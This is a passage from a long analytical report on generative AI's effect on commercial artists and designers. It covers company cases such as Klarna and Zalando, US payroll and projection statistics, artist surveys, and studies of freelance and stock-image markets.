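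BlueFocus (2026) reported revenue of $10.07 billion for 2025 and classed $546 million of it, or 5.4 percent, as "AI-driven", up from about $15 million in 2023. We can learn almost nothing about designers from this growth, because 82 percent of the group's revenue came from buying advertising space abroad for its clients.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used Midjourney, DALL-E and Adobe Firefly to make more than 1,000 images for its app and website in the first quarter of 2024. The time to develop an image fell from six weeks to seven days, according to ThePrint, and Klarna's marketing chief, David Sandström, said the company had "removed the need for stock imagery". Klarna said it saved $6 million on image production. It saved another $4 million by spending 25 percent less on outside suppliers of translation, production and social media work, according to *AI helps Klarna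 cut marketing agency spend by 25%*, a company announcement that Finextra published unedited.

The $6 million saving is hard to interpret. If it is an annual figure and Klarna kept making 4,000 images a year, the company saved $1,500 per image. That is believable if the images replaced commissioned photo shoots, but far too high if most of them replaced stock photographs. Sandström also said that pictures for occasions such as Valentine's Day would once have been very costly, so part of the saving may be the price of pictures that Klarna would not otherwise have ordered.

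Digiday reported that Klarna spent the savings on advertising space. The figures cover one quarter and come from Klarna, which wanted to be seen as a leader in AI.

In the same year, Klarna's chief executive talked of shrinking the company to about 2,000 employees, and Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna hoped AI could do the work of several marketing employees. Even combined with the $10 million, these statements do not show that Klarna had replaced its staff artists, because the headcount goal covered the entire company and the savings Klarna listed were in image production and supplier contracts.

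### Zalando

Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers, is the most informative case because it covers 2024 to 2026 and includes a cut in salaried jobs. AI made about 70 percent of its editorial campaign images in the last quarter of 2024, according to Reuters' *Zalando uses AI to speed up marketing campaigns, cut costs* (2025). Matthias Haase, the vice president in charge of content, said AI had reduced costs by 90 percent and shortened production from 6–8 weeks to 3–4 days.

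Zalando (2026) said in May 2026 that AI accounted for 90 percent of the marketing content on its own site and app. This excludes product pages and advertising elsewhere, and people still produce the main seasonal campaigns. The company's interviewer said the share had been "almost zero" a year earlier, which conflicts with the 70 percent reported for 2024. The two figures may cover different kinds of content, but the discrepancy makes them poor evidence of how fast the change happened.

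A high share of AI images also doesn't prove that human work disappeared. If a studio shoots 1,000 pictures a year and then adds 9,000 generated ones, AI's share is 90 percent even though the photographers are as busy as before. Some of Zalando's output is certainly new. The company used to find it too expensive to adapt every campaign to its 27 markets. It has also made 170,000 videos from existing product photographs, which it says was not feasible with traditional methods.

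Haase told Reuters in 2025 that fashion shoots would still be needed and that he didn't see AI making creative people redundant. Eight months later, Zalando announced that it would close its Content Solutions division and cut 180 jobs in Berlin between July and December 2026. The division, which served brands that sell through Zalando, had previously produced product images, according to Eurofound's *Zalando, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2026), an entry in the EU agency's database of large job cuts.

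Zalando explained the closure by saying that outside providers could make content more flexibly, more cheaply and in larger quantities than its own team. It didn't attribute the closure to AI. AI may have contributed if those providers are cheap because they use it, but lower wages or bigger studios could also explain their prices. The 180 people probably included managers and coordinators as well as photographers and retouchers.

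An undated Zalando job advertisement, *Snr. Account Partner Manager Content Supply Network (all genders)*, is for a post in Zalando Content Solutions that involves helping to expand production through external partners. At least part of the division's work is therefore managing people outside the company who make pictures.

Zalando has also advertised for a full-time retoucher in Berlin, under the title *AI Creative Retoucher (all genders)*. Applicants need three to four years of experience and a portfolio that includes work with AI tools. The retoucher would correct colours and compose images, but also create whole scenes and help brainstorm ideas. The salaried job has survived in a broader form, though a beginner could not get it.

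### From one approved design to 3,000 files

Suppose the supermarket's coffee advertisement now goes to an in-house team or a holding company's production unit that has automated its adaptation work. The process would run roughly like this.

1. A designer separates the approved advertisement into parts, such as the packet, background, headline, price and logo, and decides which of them the software may change.
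2. The team makes a digital twin, a detailed three-dimensional model of the packet. NVIDIA, which supplies the chips for a system Zalando uses, puts the time to scan a shoe at about seven minutes. One scan can provide plain product pictures, campaign images and videos that used to need separate shoots.
3. A producer lists the versions needed. Twenty formats in ten languages, with five backgrounds and three headlines, make 3,000 files.
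4. The software generates the backgrounds, translates the text and fits everything into each format.
5. A second program compares the packet in each file with photographs of the real one and flags differences.
6. Designers repair the flagged files and look through a sample of the rest. Someone with the authority to do so approves the batch.
7. The team publishes the files under labels that record what changed in each version, and uses the clicks and sales to plan the next batch.

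The fifth step is quite new. Zalando is building what it calls a "product truth" engine, which checks colour, construction and brand marks against the original photographs. An image generator with incomplete information may add a seam or a pocket that looks convincing but doesn't exist. In August, Zalando (2026) said that relying on the human eye to catch such errors "is not scalable". Zalando is therefore also automating much of the checking that optimists expect artists to move into.

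People still direct the work at the beginning and review it at the end. At Zalando, stylists, art directors and production teams choose which trends to follow and how a brand should look, and they judge whether a technically correct picture still seems generic or wrong for the brand. The hours of human work in between depend on how often the software makes mistakes, as with the earlier batch of 180 files. Adapting 3,000 files by hand at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours. If the checking program flags 5 percent of them and each repair takes ten minutes, the designers spend 25 hours on repairs. If it flags 30 percent, they spend 150 hours, a fifth of the original time.

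Companies that sell these systems report similar savings. Microsoft claims that digital twins reduced Nestlé's time and costs by 70 percent, and that artists can spend the hours they save on storytelling and strategy. Employers won't necessarily pay the same number of artists to do that work.

AI can also add work at the start of the process. Nadja Bellan-White, who runs the agency M&C Saatchi in North America, estimates that clients now use AI to write 85 percent of the briefs they send. Some of these briefs run to hundreds of pages without much of an idea in them, according to Bradley (2026), in *Agencies find AI overuse is leading to brief bloat*, so agency staff have to find out what the client wants.

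### How far this has spread

Unilever, Coca-Cola and L'Oréal were among the first to produce advertising with generative AI on a large scale. By October 2026, smaller companies had followed. *Marketing's upper middle embraces AI creative production* (Bradley, 2026) describes in-house AI production at the hotel chain Wyndham, the consumer health company Opella and the betting company BetMGM. *More Ads Than Answers* (Brinsa, 2026) collects the results their executives reported to Digiday.

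Wyndham's five-person team uses software from the firm Adora to turn real photographs of its hotels into many versions for Instagram. The company says it makes 15 times as many images and videos as before and has cut the time for concepts, production and approval by 75 percent. If that means 75 percent less time for each item, total hours have almost quadrupled, which would support the view that cheap production creates work. If it means 75 percent less time overall, each item takes one sixtieth as long as before, which would support the opposite view.

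Opella's in-house team of 85 people uses AI to write briefs and to draw and animate characters such as Nigel, the owl that advertises an allergy medicine. Output has risen twentyfold to more than 20,000 pieces, or about 235 per person, and most are adaptations for different languages and markets. Automated production can still need many employees, but these figures don't show whether AI made the team larger or smaller.

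BetMGM's 120-person creative department uses AI for images and video, but people still make anything that shows betting odds. "You can't hold AI accountable," said Victor Gonzalez, its senior director of creative. Wrong odds could get the company into trouble with a regulator, so people do this work even though the layouts may be simple.

All three companies still use agencies, mainly for large campaigns and outside advice. Agencies could lose other work, since a client that can make its own variants no longer has to order each one from them. Brinsa cites a 2025 survey by the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, in which half of agencies said they were worried about brands bringing AI work in-house.

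The trend extends beyond these three. Will Hanschell, who runs the AI advertising platform Pencil, told Bradley that its fastest-growing group of clients was companies with annual income below $1 billion. In a survey by the software company XR, 88 percent of American advertisers used AI in creative production and nearly half used it daily, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *88% of US advertisers now use AI in creative production* (2026). The 88 percent figure doesn't measure how much of the work AI does, since an advertiser that drafts one script with a chatbot may count as a user.

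Adoption has been slower in high-end advertising. MediaPost's *AI Creative Excellence* (June 2026) reported that the World Federation of Advertisers found "slow progress" in bringing AI into campaigns good enough to win awards.

### Cutting suppliers and cutting staff

Reports that a company is replacing designers with AI often don't distinguish between designers on staff and those hired from outside, and the cases look different when the two groups are separated.

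| Company | Who loses work | Company's stated reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueFocus, 2023 | Outside designers, copywriters and short-term contractors | AI, and keeping skills in the company | Email confirmed by an employee and the company |
| Klarna, 2024 | Outside marketing suppliers and sellers of stock images | AI | Company's own figures |
| About You, 2026 | Product photographers, whether staff or outside | Lower cost through AI | Plan reported by the trade press |
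| Zalando, 2026 | 180 employees in Berlin | Cheaper and more flexible outside providers | Announcement recorded by Eurofound |

The cases mostly show companies cutting back on outside suppliers. Only Zalando clearly cut salaried staff. It sent work to suppliers and gave a reason other than AI for the cuts. None of the cases establishes that a company dismissed a large group of staff artists because software had taken over their work.

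Companies can cut suppliers more easily than staff because they can stop placing orders without paying severance or negotiating with employee representatives. Rest of World found this pattern in 2023, when many of the outsourced workers it interviewed in several countries, including designers in Cairo, said generative AI was already changing demand for their work. Staff cuts may come later, once companies have no outside contracts left to end.

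Cutting spending on suppliers can also eliminate salaried jobs at those suppliers. If half of the $4 million that Klarna stopped spending had paid wages at the median for American graphic designers, $62,960, the cut would equal about 32 full-time jobs. Those jobs would be spread across translation firms, production studios and social media agencies, so none would appear in Klarna's headcount. The net loss from Zalando's closure could be smaller than the 180 jobs cut from its payroll, because the outside studios may hire some photographers and retouchers to do the extra work, perhaps in another country.

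## What employment statistics and surveys show so far

According to Adobe's compilation of the latest official statistics, employers had 7.7 percent fewer graphic designers on staff in May 2025 than a year earlier. The statistics count agencies, advertisers, studios and their suppliers together.

| Graphic designers on US payrolls | Number | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 212,720 | $58,910 |
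| May 2024 | 214,260 | $61,300 |
| May 2025 | 197,830 | $62,960 |

The 2023 figures and the 2024 median pay come directly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employment of film and video editors fell by an even larger share, 11.3 percent, from 28,860 to 25,610.

The loss of 16,430 designers is far too large to be a sampling error. In 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the standard error of its count at 0.7 percent, or about 1,500 people. But some of the loss probably happened earlier than the table suggests, because each count pools three years of employers' answers. Judging by the dates in the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the May 2025 count keeps four of the previous count's six half-yearly survey rounds and replaces the two from November 2021 and May 2022.

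If the Bureau simply averaged the rounds, the two newest would have to show about 49,000 fewer designers than the two they replaced, a fall of roughly a fifth in three years. This is only a rough guide because the real method is more complicated. The replaced rounds date from the hiring boom after the pandemic, when few people had used an image generator, so the drop reflects both the end of the boom and the arrival of AI, and the count can't separate their effects. Some designers may also have moved into website and app design, which the Bureau counts separately.

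Comparisons with 2019, the last year before the pandemic, are less reliable. The 2019 estimates mixed an old and a new job classification, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2020). The May 2021 estimates were the first to use only the new one.

### Pay

Pay has changed much less than the number of designers. The last column of the table shows Adobe's calculation of the ten-year change in median pay after inflation. The 2024 figures for art directors, animators and designers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

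| US occupation | Median staff pay, May 2024 | Median staff pay, May 2025 | Real change, 2015 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art directors | $111,040 | $114,850 | −5.8% |
| Special effects artists and animators | $99,800 | $102,030 | +17.4% |
| Film and video editors | $70,980 | $75,420 | −10.1% |
| Graphic designers | $61,300 | $62,960 | −1.2% |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | $60,560 | $55,490 | −12.1% |

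Art directors' real pay fell below its 2015 level in 2016, and video editors' real pay did so in 2017, so generative AI can't have started either decline. The timing fits AI better for fine artists, whose real pay peaked around 2021 and then fell steeply. But few fine artists are on payrolls, and Adobe warns against reading much into a single year's change for such a small group. Photographers are also hard to follow in payroll data because most are self-employed.

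Median pay can also rise because people lose their jobs. If a studio employs five designers on $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000 and dismisses the two lowest-paid, the median rises from $60,000 to $70,000 although nobody has had a raise. Adobe suggests that something similar happened to video editors, whose median pay rose by 6.3 percent in the year their number fell by 11.3 percent. Steady pay is therefore weak evidence that employers need as many artists as before.

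### The 18 occupations linked to AI

The Bureau had earlier named 18 occupations, including graphic designers, that it expected AI to affect. Employment in the group fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent, according to Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show*. Gizmodo credits Bloomberg with noticing that including medical secretaries masked part of the decline. Without them, employment in the group fell by 1.6 percent.

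One reason to leave out medical secretaries is that demand for health care is growing regardless of AI. But excluding an occupation because it grew always makes the remaining group look worse, so the 1.6 percent figure should be read with some caution.

The group is also a poor guide to artists in general, because it consists mostly of secretaries, sales representatives and customer service staff and leaves out illustrators, photographers, animators and video editors. It is mainly useful here as a comparison. Graphic design jobs declined almost five times as fast as jobs in the group without medical secretaries, and faster than customer service jobs, which fell 4.8 percent. Whatever the cause, designers lost jobs faster than most of the office workers whom the Bureau expected AI to affect.

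### How the official outlook changed

Every year, the Bureau publishes a new ten-year projection for each occupation, counting the self-employed. For graphic designers, O*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends* reproduces the projection that starts in 2022, and SNHU's *Graphic Design*, a university careers page, gives the next. The Bureau's *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) gives the third, and Adobe gives the number of openings. WageDex's *Art Director Job Outlook* (2026) gives the latest.

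| Projection period | Change in graphic designer jobs | Openings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2032 | +3% | 22,800 |
| 2023 to 2033 | +2% | 21,100 |
| 2024 to 2034 | +2.1% | 20,000 |
| 2025 to 2035 | −1.7% (reported by WageDex) | 16,000 |

WageDex, a private website, compiles tables from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its entry for animators matches the Bureau's own career profile, with 4,200 openings a year and a change in employment that rounds to zero, so its figure for designers is probably right too. A shrinking occupation can still have 16,000 openings a year because most openings come from people who retire or change occupation.

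The outlook for designers worsened, while projected job growth for the whole economy rose slightly, from 3.1 to 3.5 percent. Projected growth for animators fell from 1.6 percent to roughly zero, and the projected decline for fine artists deepened from 1.2 to 2.9 percent. Projected growth for art directors stayed at 4.2 percent. The Bureau's estimates of current employment moved similarly between 2024 and 2025, falling from 57,100 to 51,900 for animators but rising from 135,000 to 140,200 for art directors.

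The Bureau makes a projection in four steps.

1. It projects the size of the labour force from the population.
2. It projects the whole economy, assuming that nearly everyone who wants a job in the final year has one.
3. It divides output and jobs among about 300 industries.
4. It divides each industry's jobs among about 800 occupations. Staff adjust an occupation's share if they find convincing evidence of a lasting change.

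AI affects the result for designers mainly in the last step, when the Bureau estimates their share of an industry's jobs. Suppose an industry has 100,000 jobs, 5 percent of them for designers, and the Bureau expects it to grow by 4 percent. If designers keep their share, their number rises from 5,000 to 5,200. If the Bureau lowers their share to 4.7 percent, their number falls to 4,888 even though the industry grows.

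These projections lag because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and adjusts shares only after evidence has built up. A general rise in productivity doesn't change the projected number of jobs, since the Bureau assumes the economy will produce more. Faster productivity growth in some industries than in others would change it, but the Bureau has no data for estimating those differences and prefers not to guess.

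In its 2024–34 overview, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected AI to help designers produce first drafts faster and move on to later stages of the work, which would limit demand for designers without reducing their number. The Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists arts and design among the fields where it made most of its AI-related changes for 2025–35. AI is therefore a likely reason for the downgrade, though the drop in payroll jobs may also have contributed.

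The Bureau asks readers to focus more on the direction of a projection than on its exact value. That is good advice here, because the number of designers on payrolls fell in one year by more than four times the percentage that the Bureau expects the occupation to lose in ten. If the latest fall continues for another year, the projection will look far too optimistic.

### Earnings, jobs and hours compared

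A fall in employment doesn't show what caused it. To look for the cause, the earlier study that found no general collapse in artists' earnings used difference-in-differences, comparing how American artistic occupations with more and less exposure to AI changed after generative AI spread in late 2022. It combined three sources of data. Employers' reports give a clear count of payroll jobs and wages. Household surveys also cover freelancers and the self-employed, and let researchers adjust for age and other characteristics. The third source is a survey that follows the same people over time and includes questions about how they use AI.

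Most estimates of the difference in earnings are close to zero, and a few are slightly positive. Some versions of the analysis show weaker job growth in exposed occupations, but the employment estimates are imprecise and change with the method.

Exposure was more clearly linked to working hours, which seem to have increased. Artists may be producing more drafts and spending more time on coordination without earning more for it. Or they may still be learning to use the tools, in which case the extra hours could disappear. In the survey that follows individuals, artists mostly used AI for ideas, drafts and learning, and seldom for the final product, which fits either explanation. Frequent users reported both more job satisfaction and more burnout, but much of this link disappeared when the analysis compared the same people over time, perhaps because people in demanding jobs use AI more.

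The study's main weakness for commercial artists is that its measure of exposure, like most others, covers only language models, so writers count as more exposed than illustrators. If AI lowered the earnings of writers and illustrators by 5 percent each, the study would find no difference between them and therefore no effect. It is good evidence that language models hadn't caused a collapse in the pay of the artists most exposed to them, but weak evidence about how image generators affected illustrators.

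### Job postings

Employers can stop advertising jobs long before their staff numbers fall, so job postings should give an earlier signal. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) used postings that the data company Lightcast collected from company websites and job boards. It counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.2 out of 1 on Anthropic's measure of exposure.

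The researchers then tracked the gap in job postings between highly exposed occupations and the rest, relative to the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Postings for exposed occupations fell relative to the others, but the decline began before 2022, so ChatGPT can't have started it, and there was no clear break after its release. The gap has been stable since 2023, but it should have widened if the technology were gradually replacing workers.

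The New York Fed also compared junior and senior postings within the exposed occupations. If employers were using AI to replace beginners, junior postings should have fallen faster than senior ones, but the two moved roughly in parallel. The researchers conclude that AI may have contributed to the slowdown in hiring but is not its main cause. They acknowledge other research that found a larger fall in the number of young workers in exposed occupations. Both findings could be true if employers still advertise junior posts but fill fewer of them, or fill them with older applicants.

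This is strong evidence that ChatGPT did not cause the whole slowdown in American hiring. It is much weaker evidence about artists. They make up a small part of the sample, so a sharp fall in postings for illustrators would hardly show in an economy-wide average. The exposure scores here also rely on a language model.

Adobe counted about 10,500 American job postings for creative professionals in September 2025 and 11,300 in April 2026, a rise of 8 percent. Over the same period, the share that listed AI skills rose from 10 to 15 percent.

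The two counts come from different sources. Adobe collected the first from Indeed and two creative-work sites, Behance and Dribbble. Indeed then changed its policy, and Adobe took the second count from the data company Revelio Labs. A difference of 800 postings could easily come from the change of supplier. The time of year may also matter, since hiring varies from month to month. Adobe acknowledges the change of method, but the data don't support its headline finding that "creative hiring is up", especially since they count postings rather than hires.

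### A survey of 378 artists

Artists report much more damage than these studies find. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. The researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Jiang is also a professional illustrator.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
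|---|---|
| AI has disrupted their employment or business | 61% |
| AI has lowered their income | 54% |
| AI has made their job or client base less secure | 75% |
| AI has reduced their opportunities to earn | 90% |
| Clients or employers expect faster work | 33% |
| They never use generative AI in their work | 85% |
| They dislike generative AI | 99% |

Many artists who think AI has reduced their opportunities haven't yet lost income, as the gap between the second and fourth rows shows, so part of their alarm is about work they expect to lose or no longer see on offer. The survey didn't measure how much incomes fell, and an artist can't always know whether a client left because of AI.

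The percentages are unreliable as estimates for all artists because of how the researchers recruited respondents. They found 35 people through flyers at an artists' convention and through artists they trusted. The other 343 came from online communities on sites such as Bluesky, Tumblr and Discord, where Jiang invited artists from his own network. The online respondents had to provide evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio, but this check didn't make their opinions more representative. The invitation described an unpaid study of AI's impact on the workplace, so people with a grievance had more reason to answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have produced too many strong and negative responses.

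Even with a large response bias, the survey would imply that many artists had lost income. If artists who had lost income were three times as likely to answer as those who hadn't, the 54 percent in the survey would correspond to about 28 percent of all artists.

In Adobe's April 2026 survey of 403 American creative professionals, about 86 percent were positive about AI on balance. The two surveys must have reached very different groups, and neither shows what the average artist thinks. But 46 percent of Adobe's respondents also said they were likely to call AI a threat to their profession. This result is more persuasive than the enthusiasm because Adobe gains nothing from it.

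Few studies report separately on staff artists, but the written answers to Jiang and colleagues give some idea of their situation. Artists whose superiors encouraged AI use tended to have formal jobs, while those whose clients discouraged it were mostly freelancers or people who dealt with clients directly. One employee said a boss had told them that anyone who wanted a future at the company had to embrace AI. Another respondent, an art director and concept artist, had been fired. Salaried artists may therefore have less freedom to refuse AI than freelancers, who can look for clients that don't want it used.

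### How steady averages and alarmed artists can both be right

In the official data, median pay and broad comparisons of exposed occupations show little change, but the number of graphic designers and video editors on payrolls has dropped considerably. Artists can have good reasons to worry even where the averages are steady.

A small fall in employment can mean a large fall in hiring. In the 2024–34 projections, graphic designers had about 266,000 jobs and 20,000 openings a year. If employers left half of those openings unfilled for a year, employment would fall by less than 4 percent, but a designer looking for work would find half as many openings. Designers who kept their jobs would also have fewer places to go if their employer refused a raise.

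The dates also differ. The payroll count ends in May 2025, whereas Jiang and colleagues surveyed artists in the winter of 2025–26. If employers cut jobs in the second half of 2025, artists could report it in the survey, but the official count for that period did not yet exist.

Work can get worse without anyone losing a job. A designer who used to have a week for a layout and now has two days still appears in the statistics as one employee on the same salary. So does a designer who now works longer hours for the same salary and therefore earns less per hour.

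The sources differ most in whom they count. Three quarters of the artists in the Carnegie Mellon survey lived mainly from their art, but many of them were freelancers, whom the payroll count leaves out. If an illustrator loses half her commissions, even a household survey will record her as employed as long as she has some paid work.

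## What happened to freelancers and stock image sellers

Freelance platforms and stock image marketplaces record every order, so their data can show lost commissions that payroll counts and household surveys miss. The data also change sooner, partly because companies can drop freelancers, like other suppliers, without paying severance. Another reason, according to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, is that freelancers usually sell well-defined tasks, such as designing a logo, that require little knowledge of the company. An employee, by contrast, usually keeps the job when AI takes over only some of its tasks.

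Suppose a company uses 100 web banners a year. It orders 50 from freelancers, and its staff designer makes the other 50 in a tenth of her working time. If the company then uses AI to make all 100, the freelancers lose 50 orders in the first year, while the designer keeps her job and has that time free.

### The first fall in image jobs

In the year after image generators arrived, clients on one large freelance platform posted 17 percent fewer image jobs than the trend in other work would have predicted. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, based this estimate on 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. They grouped the posts by the skills clients asked for, then compared graphic design and 3D modelling with data entry, audio and video work, which they expected AI to affect less.

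The 2024 working paper by Demirci and colleagues reports that job posts fell by 18.5 percent for graphic design and 15.6 percent for 3D modelling. Image jobs were already down by about 13 percent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the image generators probably had a separate effect. Estimates of the overall fall from three other statistical methods ranged from 10 to 16 percent, though one method showed almost no fall in 3D modelling.

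The 17 percent fall is an average over 61 countries, so a country with few posts counts as much as one with thousands. The platform's total number of image jobs may have fallen much less. Image jobs rose from 27.6 percent of posts before the generators arrived to 30.2 percent afterwards, while data entry, audio and video jobs rose from 12.2 to 13.5 percent, so the ratio between the two groups hardly changed. Both shares rose because writing and programming jobs fell faster.

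Other early studies found smaller effects. Hui and colleagues found that designers and artists on Upwork got about 2 percent fewer jobs per month. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancers, cites 2023 research by Jing Liu and colleagues that found no fall in demand for image work on Upwork.

Demirci and colleagues also found that the remaining writing and programming jobs were more complex and better paid. This finding does not apply to design jobs. The changes were small in the working paper. Clients' maximum budgets rose by 5.7 percent and the number of skills they asked for by 0.5 percent, while the number of freelancers bidding for each job rose by 8.6 percent.

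All these results date from when image generators often drew hands with six fingers. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) uses more recent data, comparing Upwork job posts from the first half of 2025 with those from the first half of 2026.

| Upwork category | Share of posts, first half of 2025 | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
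| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Illustration lost ground while video gained, even though AI could generate video by then. People also seem to make many pictures themselves, since art and illustration accounted for 5.9 percent of the study's ChatGPT conversations but only 1.1 percent of Upwork's posts.

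These are shares of all posts, and Chin and colleagues don't publish the totals. If the total fell by 20 percent, for example, the number of video jobs fell by about 7 percent. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people believe that AI creates freelance work.

The study did find that jobs involving AI had budgets 52 percent higher than similar jobs without it. Hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked 41 percent more hours. Clients were therefore ordering bigger projects rather than paying much more per hour. These figures cover all kinds of work, including programming.

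### A stock image marketplace that let AI in

Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest marketplaces for stock images, where sellers upload finished pictures, in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. Most of its sellers are individuals or firms of two or three people, though some employ many photographers (Waikar, 2025, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*).

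In December 2022, the marketplace began accepting AI images if sellers labelled them, but it kept them out of some categories, mainly because of legal worries about pictures that show brand names. This let Goldberg and Lam compare categories with and without AI images on the same website. The marketplace also charges the same price for every image, so price cuts can't explain the changes in sales.

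The newest results appear in Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), the announcement of a talk Goldberg gave in May 2026.

| Change relative to categories without AI | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality | +10% | +2% |

For every 100 images that customers would have bought if there were no AI, they bought 182. Of these, 110 (60 percent) were made with AI and 72 without. About a quarter of the AI sales replaced sales of human-made images, and the rest were new. Artists who didn't use AI got none of the market's growth.

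The number of these artists fell by about the same percentage as their sales, so the average artist who stayed sold roughly as many pictures as before. Some of the missing 29 percent had probably started using AI instead of leaving the marketplace.

"Quality" here means a computer model's prediction of how well an image will sell, based on its appearance. The 2 percent rise for human-made images probably came from weaker artists leaving. The evidence on variety is mixed. In 2025, Goldberg and Lam reported that variety had risen by 28 to 35 percent. In the newest version of their paper, they emphasise that AI images look much alike and that human artists have moved into niches.

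Other estimates also changed a lot. The 2025 version put the rise in total sales at 39 percent, less than half the newest figure. In both versions, total sales rose and sales of human-made images fell, so the direction of each change is more reliable than its size.

The study may also overstate the losses. If a photographer switches from landscapes to branded products, human output falls in a category with AI and rises in one without it, so the comparison counts the move twice.

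In the 2025 version, human artists fared better in categories that show people. Sellers need a signed release from anyone who appears in a picture, which may be harder to get when AI generates the face.

### Cheaper drawings in China

A third study, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023), measured prices as well as orders on Mihuashi, a Chinese platform where customers commission drawings from freelance artists. It made use of a leak from NovelAI, an American company that launched a generator for anime-style pictures in October 2022. Hackers stole the model within days, and anyone could then run it for free. Most people in China had no access to image generators before the leak.

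Researchers compared full-length drawings of animation characters, which a generative AI model could produce, with wallpaper images, which it couldn't do well. They report that the average price fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and revenue rose by 56 percent.

These three numbers can't all be right. If 2.21 times as many orders bring in 0.36 times the old price, revenue falls by 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly read changes in natural logarithms (−0.643 for price, 1.21 for orders and 0.567 for revenue) as percentages. The logarithmic changes add up correctly, but they approximate percentage changes only when they are small. A change of 1.21 means that orders rose to e^1.21, or 3.35, times their old level. The table converts all their main results in this way.

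| | Price | Orders | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | −64% | +121% | +56% |
| All orders, converted | −47% | +235% | +76% |
| Completed orders only, converted | −39% | +223% | +97% |
| Orders for personal use, converted | −63% | 19 times as many | 7 times as much |
| Orders for commercial use, converted | −9% | +48% | +34% |

Dividing 1.21 by 0.643 gives an elasticity of about 1.9. Total spending rose because this is above 1, but it is well below the elasticity of almost 3 needed to save every job in the earlier example, where artists' labour made up half the price. On Mihuashi, labour makes up nearly the whole price, because the artist pays the platform only 5 percent. At the same elasticity, freelancers could therefore gain work while an agency with high overheads still cut jobs.

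The 1.9 figure is an imperfect measure of how customers react to price. Most of the new orders were for cheap pictures for personal use, such as a drawing of somebody's game character, which lower the average price even if the price of a given drawing stays the same. The price is also the lowest amount the customer offered, and only about a third of all orders were completed.

Commercial orders are closer to the work salaried artists do. They grew by about half while their price hardly fell, so something other than price must have attracted many of these customers.

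The comparison covers only two kinds of drawing, so any other event that made character drawings more popular that winter would look like an effect of AI. The data end in February 2023, less than five months after the leak. Artists who had joined before the leak still completed 97 percent of orders, perhaps because customers couldn't yet get the picture they wanted from the software alone.

In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied the same generator and found the opposite effect on Pixiv, a Japanese website where artists post drawings to attract paying fans. They compared illustrators with comic artists, who were less exposed because the generator couldn't keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. Illustrators who didn't use AI posted 10.1 percent fewer works after the launch, and those who linked to paid services posted 14.3 percent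 fewer.

Uploads don't measure income, and some illustrators may have posted less because they were busy with paid orders. But viewers also bookmarked fewer of their pictures. The declines were larger for artists who drew characters that AI users often generated, which suggests that competition from AI was at least partly responsible.

The difference between Mihuashi and Pixiv may come from what artists sell. A customer on Mihuashi describes the picture they want and asks for changes until it is right. On Pixiv and in the stock image marketplace, people choose among finished pictures, so an AI picture can replace a human one without further work.

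### Designers in Bangladesh

Many freelancers who take on routine work for Western clients live in countries with low wages. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 of them in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Eleven worked in design and media. Ten of the eleven used generative AI, and seven said AI was replacing freelance work.

One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. Another said local freelancers had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now charged $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template websites such as Canva. Even at the old $5 minimum, four logos cost as much as one month of a $20 AI subscription.

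Clients can also cite AI to negotiate a lower price without using it for the work. When one freelancer asked why a client had offered less, the client replied, "I can do this with AI, too." Other clients sent ideas they had generated with AI themselves, which the designer then had to redo.

Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". They use AI to keep up, but their competitors and clients have the same tools, so the time they save lowers their prices instead of raising their earnings. The same thing happened in the earlier example of Anna and Ben, where competition passed most of the savings to the clients.

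The interviews are better evidence of how prices fall than of how often they fall. Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices directly, 25 were students, and nobody interviewed the clients. The interviews still suggest that artists in cheaper countries who take outsourced work have little protection from AI, because it undercuts even a $5 logo.

### What companies spend on freelancers

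Moretti (2026) reports in *What the jobs report won't show* that 58.5 percent of the American companies that used freelance platforms in 2022 had stopped by the first quarter of 2026. The figure updates the Ramp study by Stevens, which tracked companies' card payments and bank transfers to platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr and to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Share of these companies' total spending | Late 2021 | Third quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
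|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance platforms | 0.66% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
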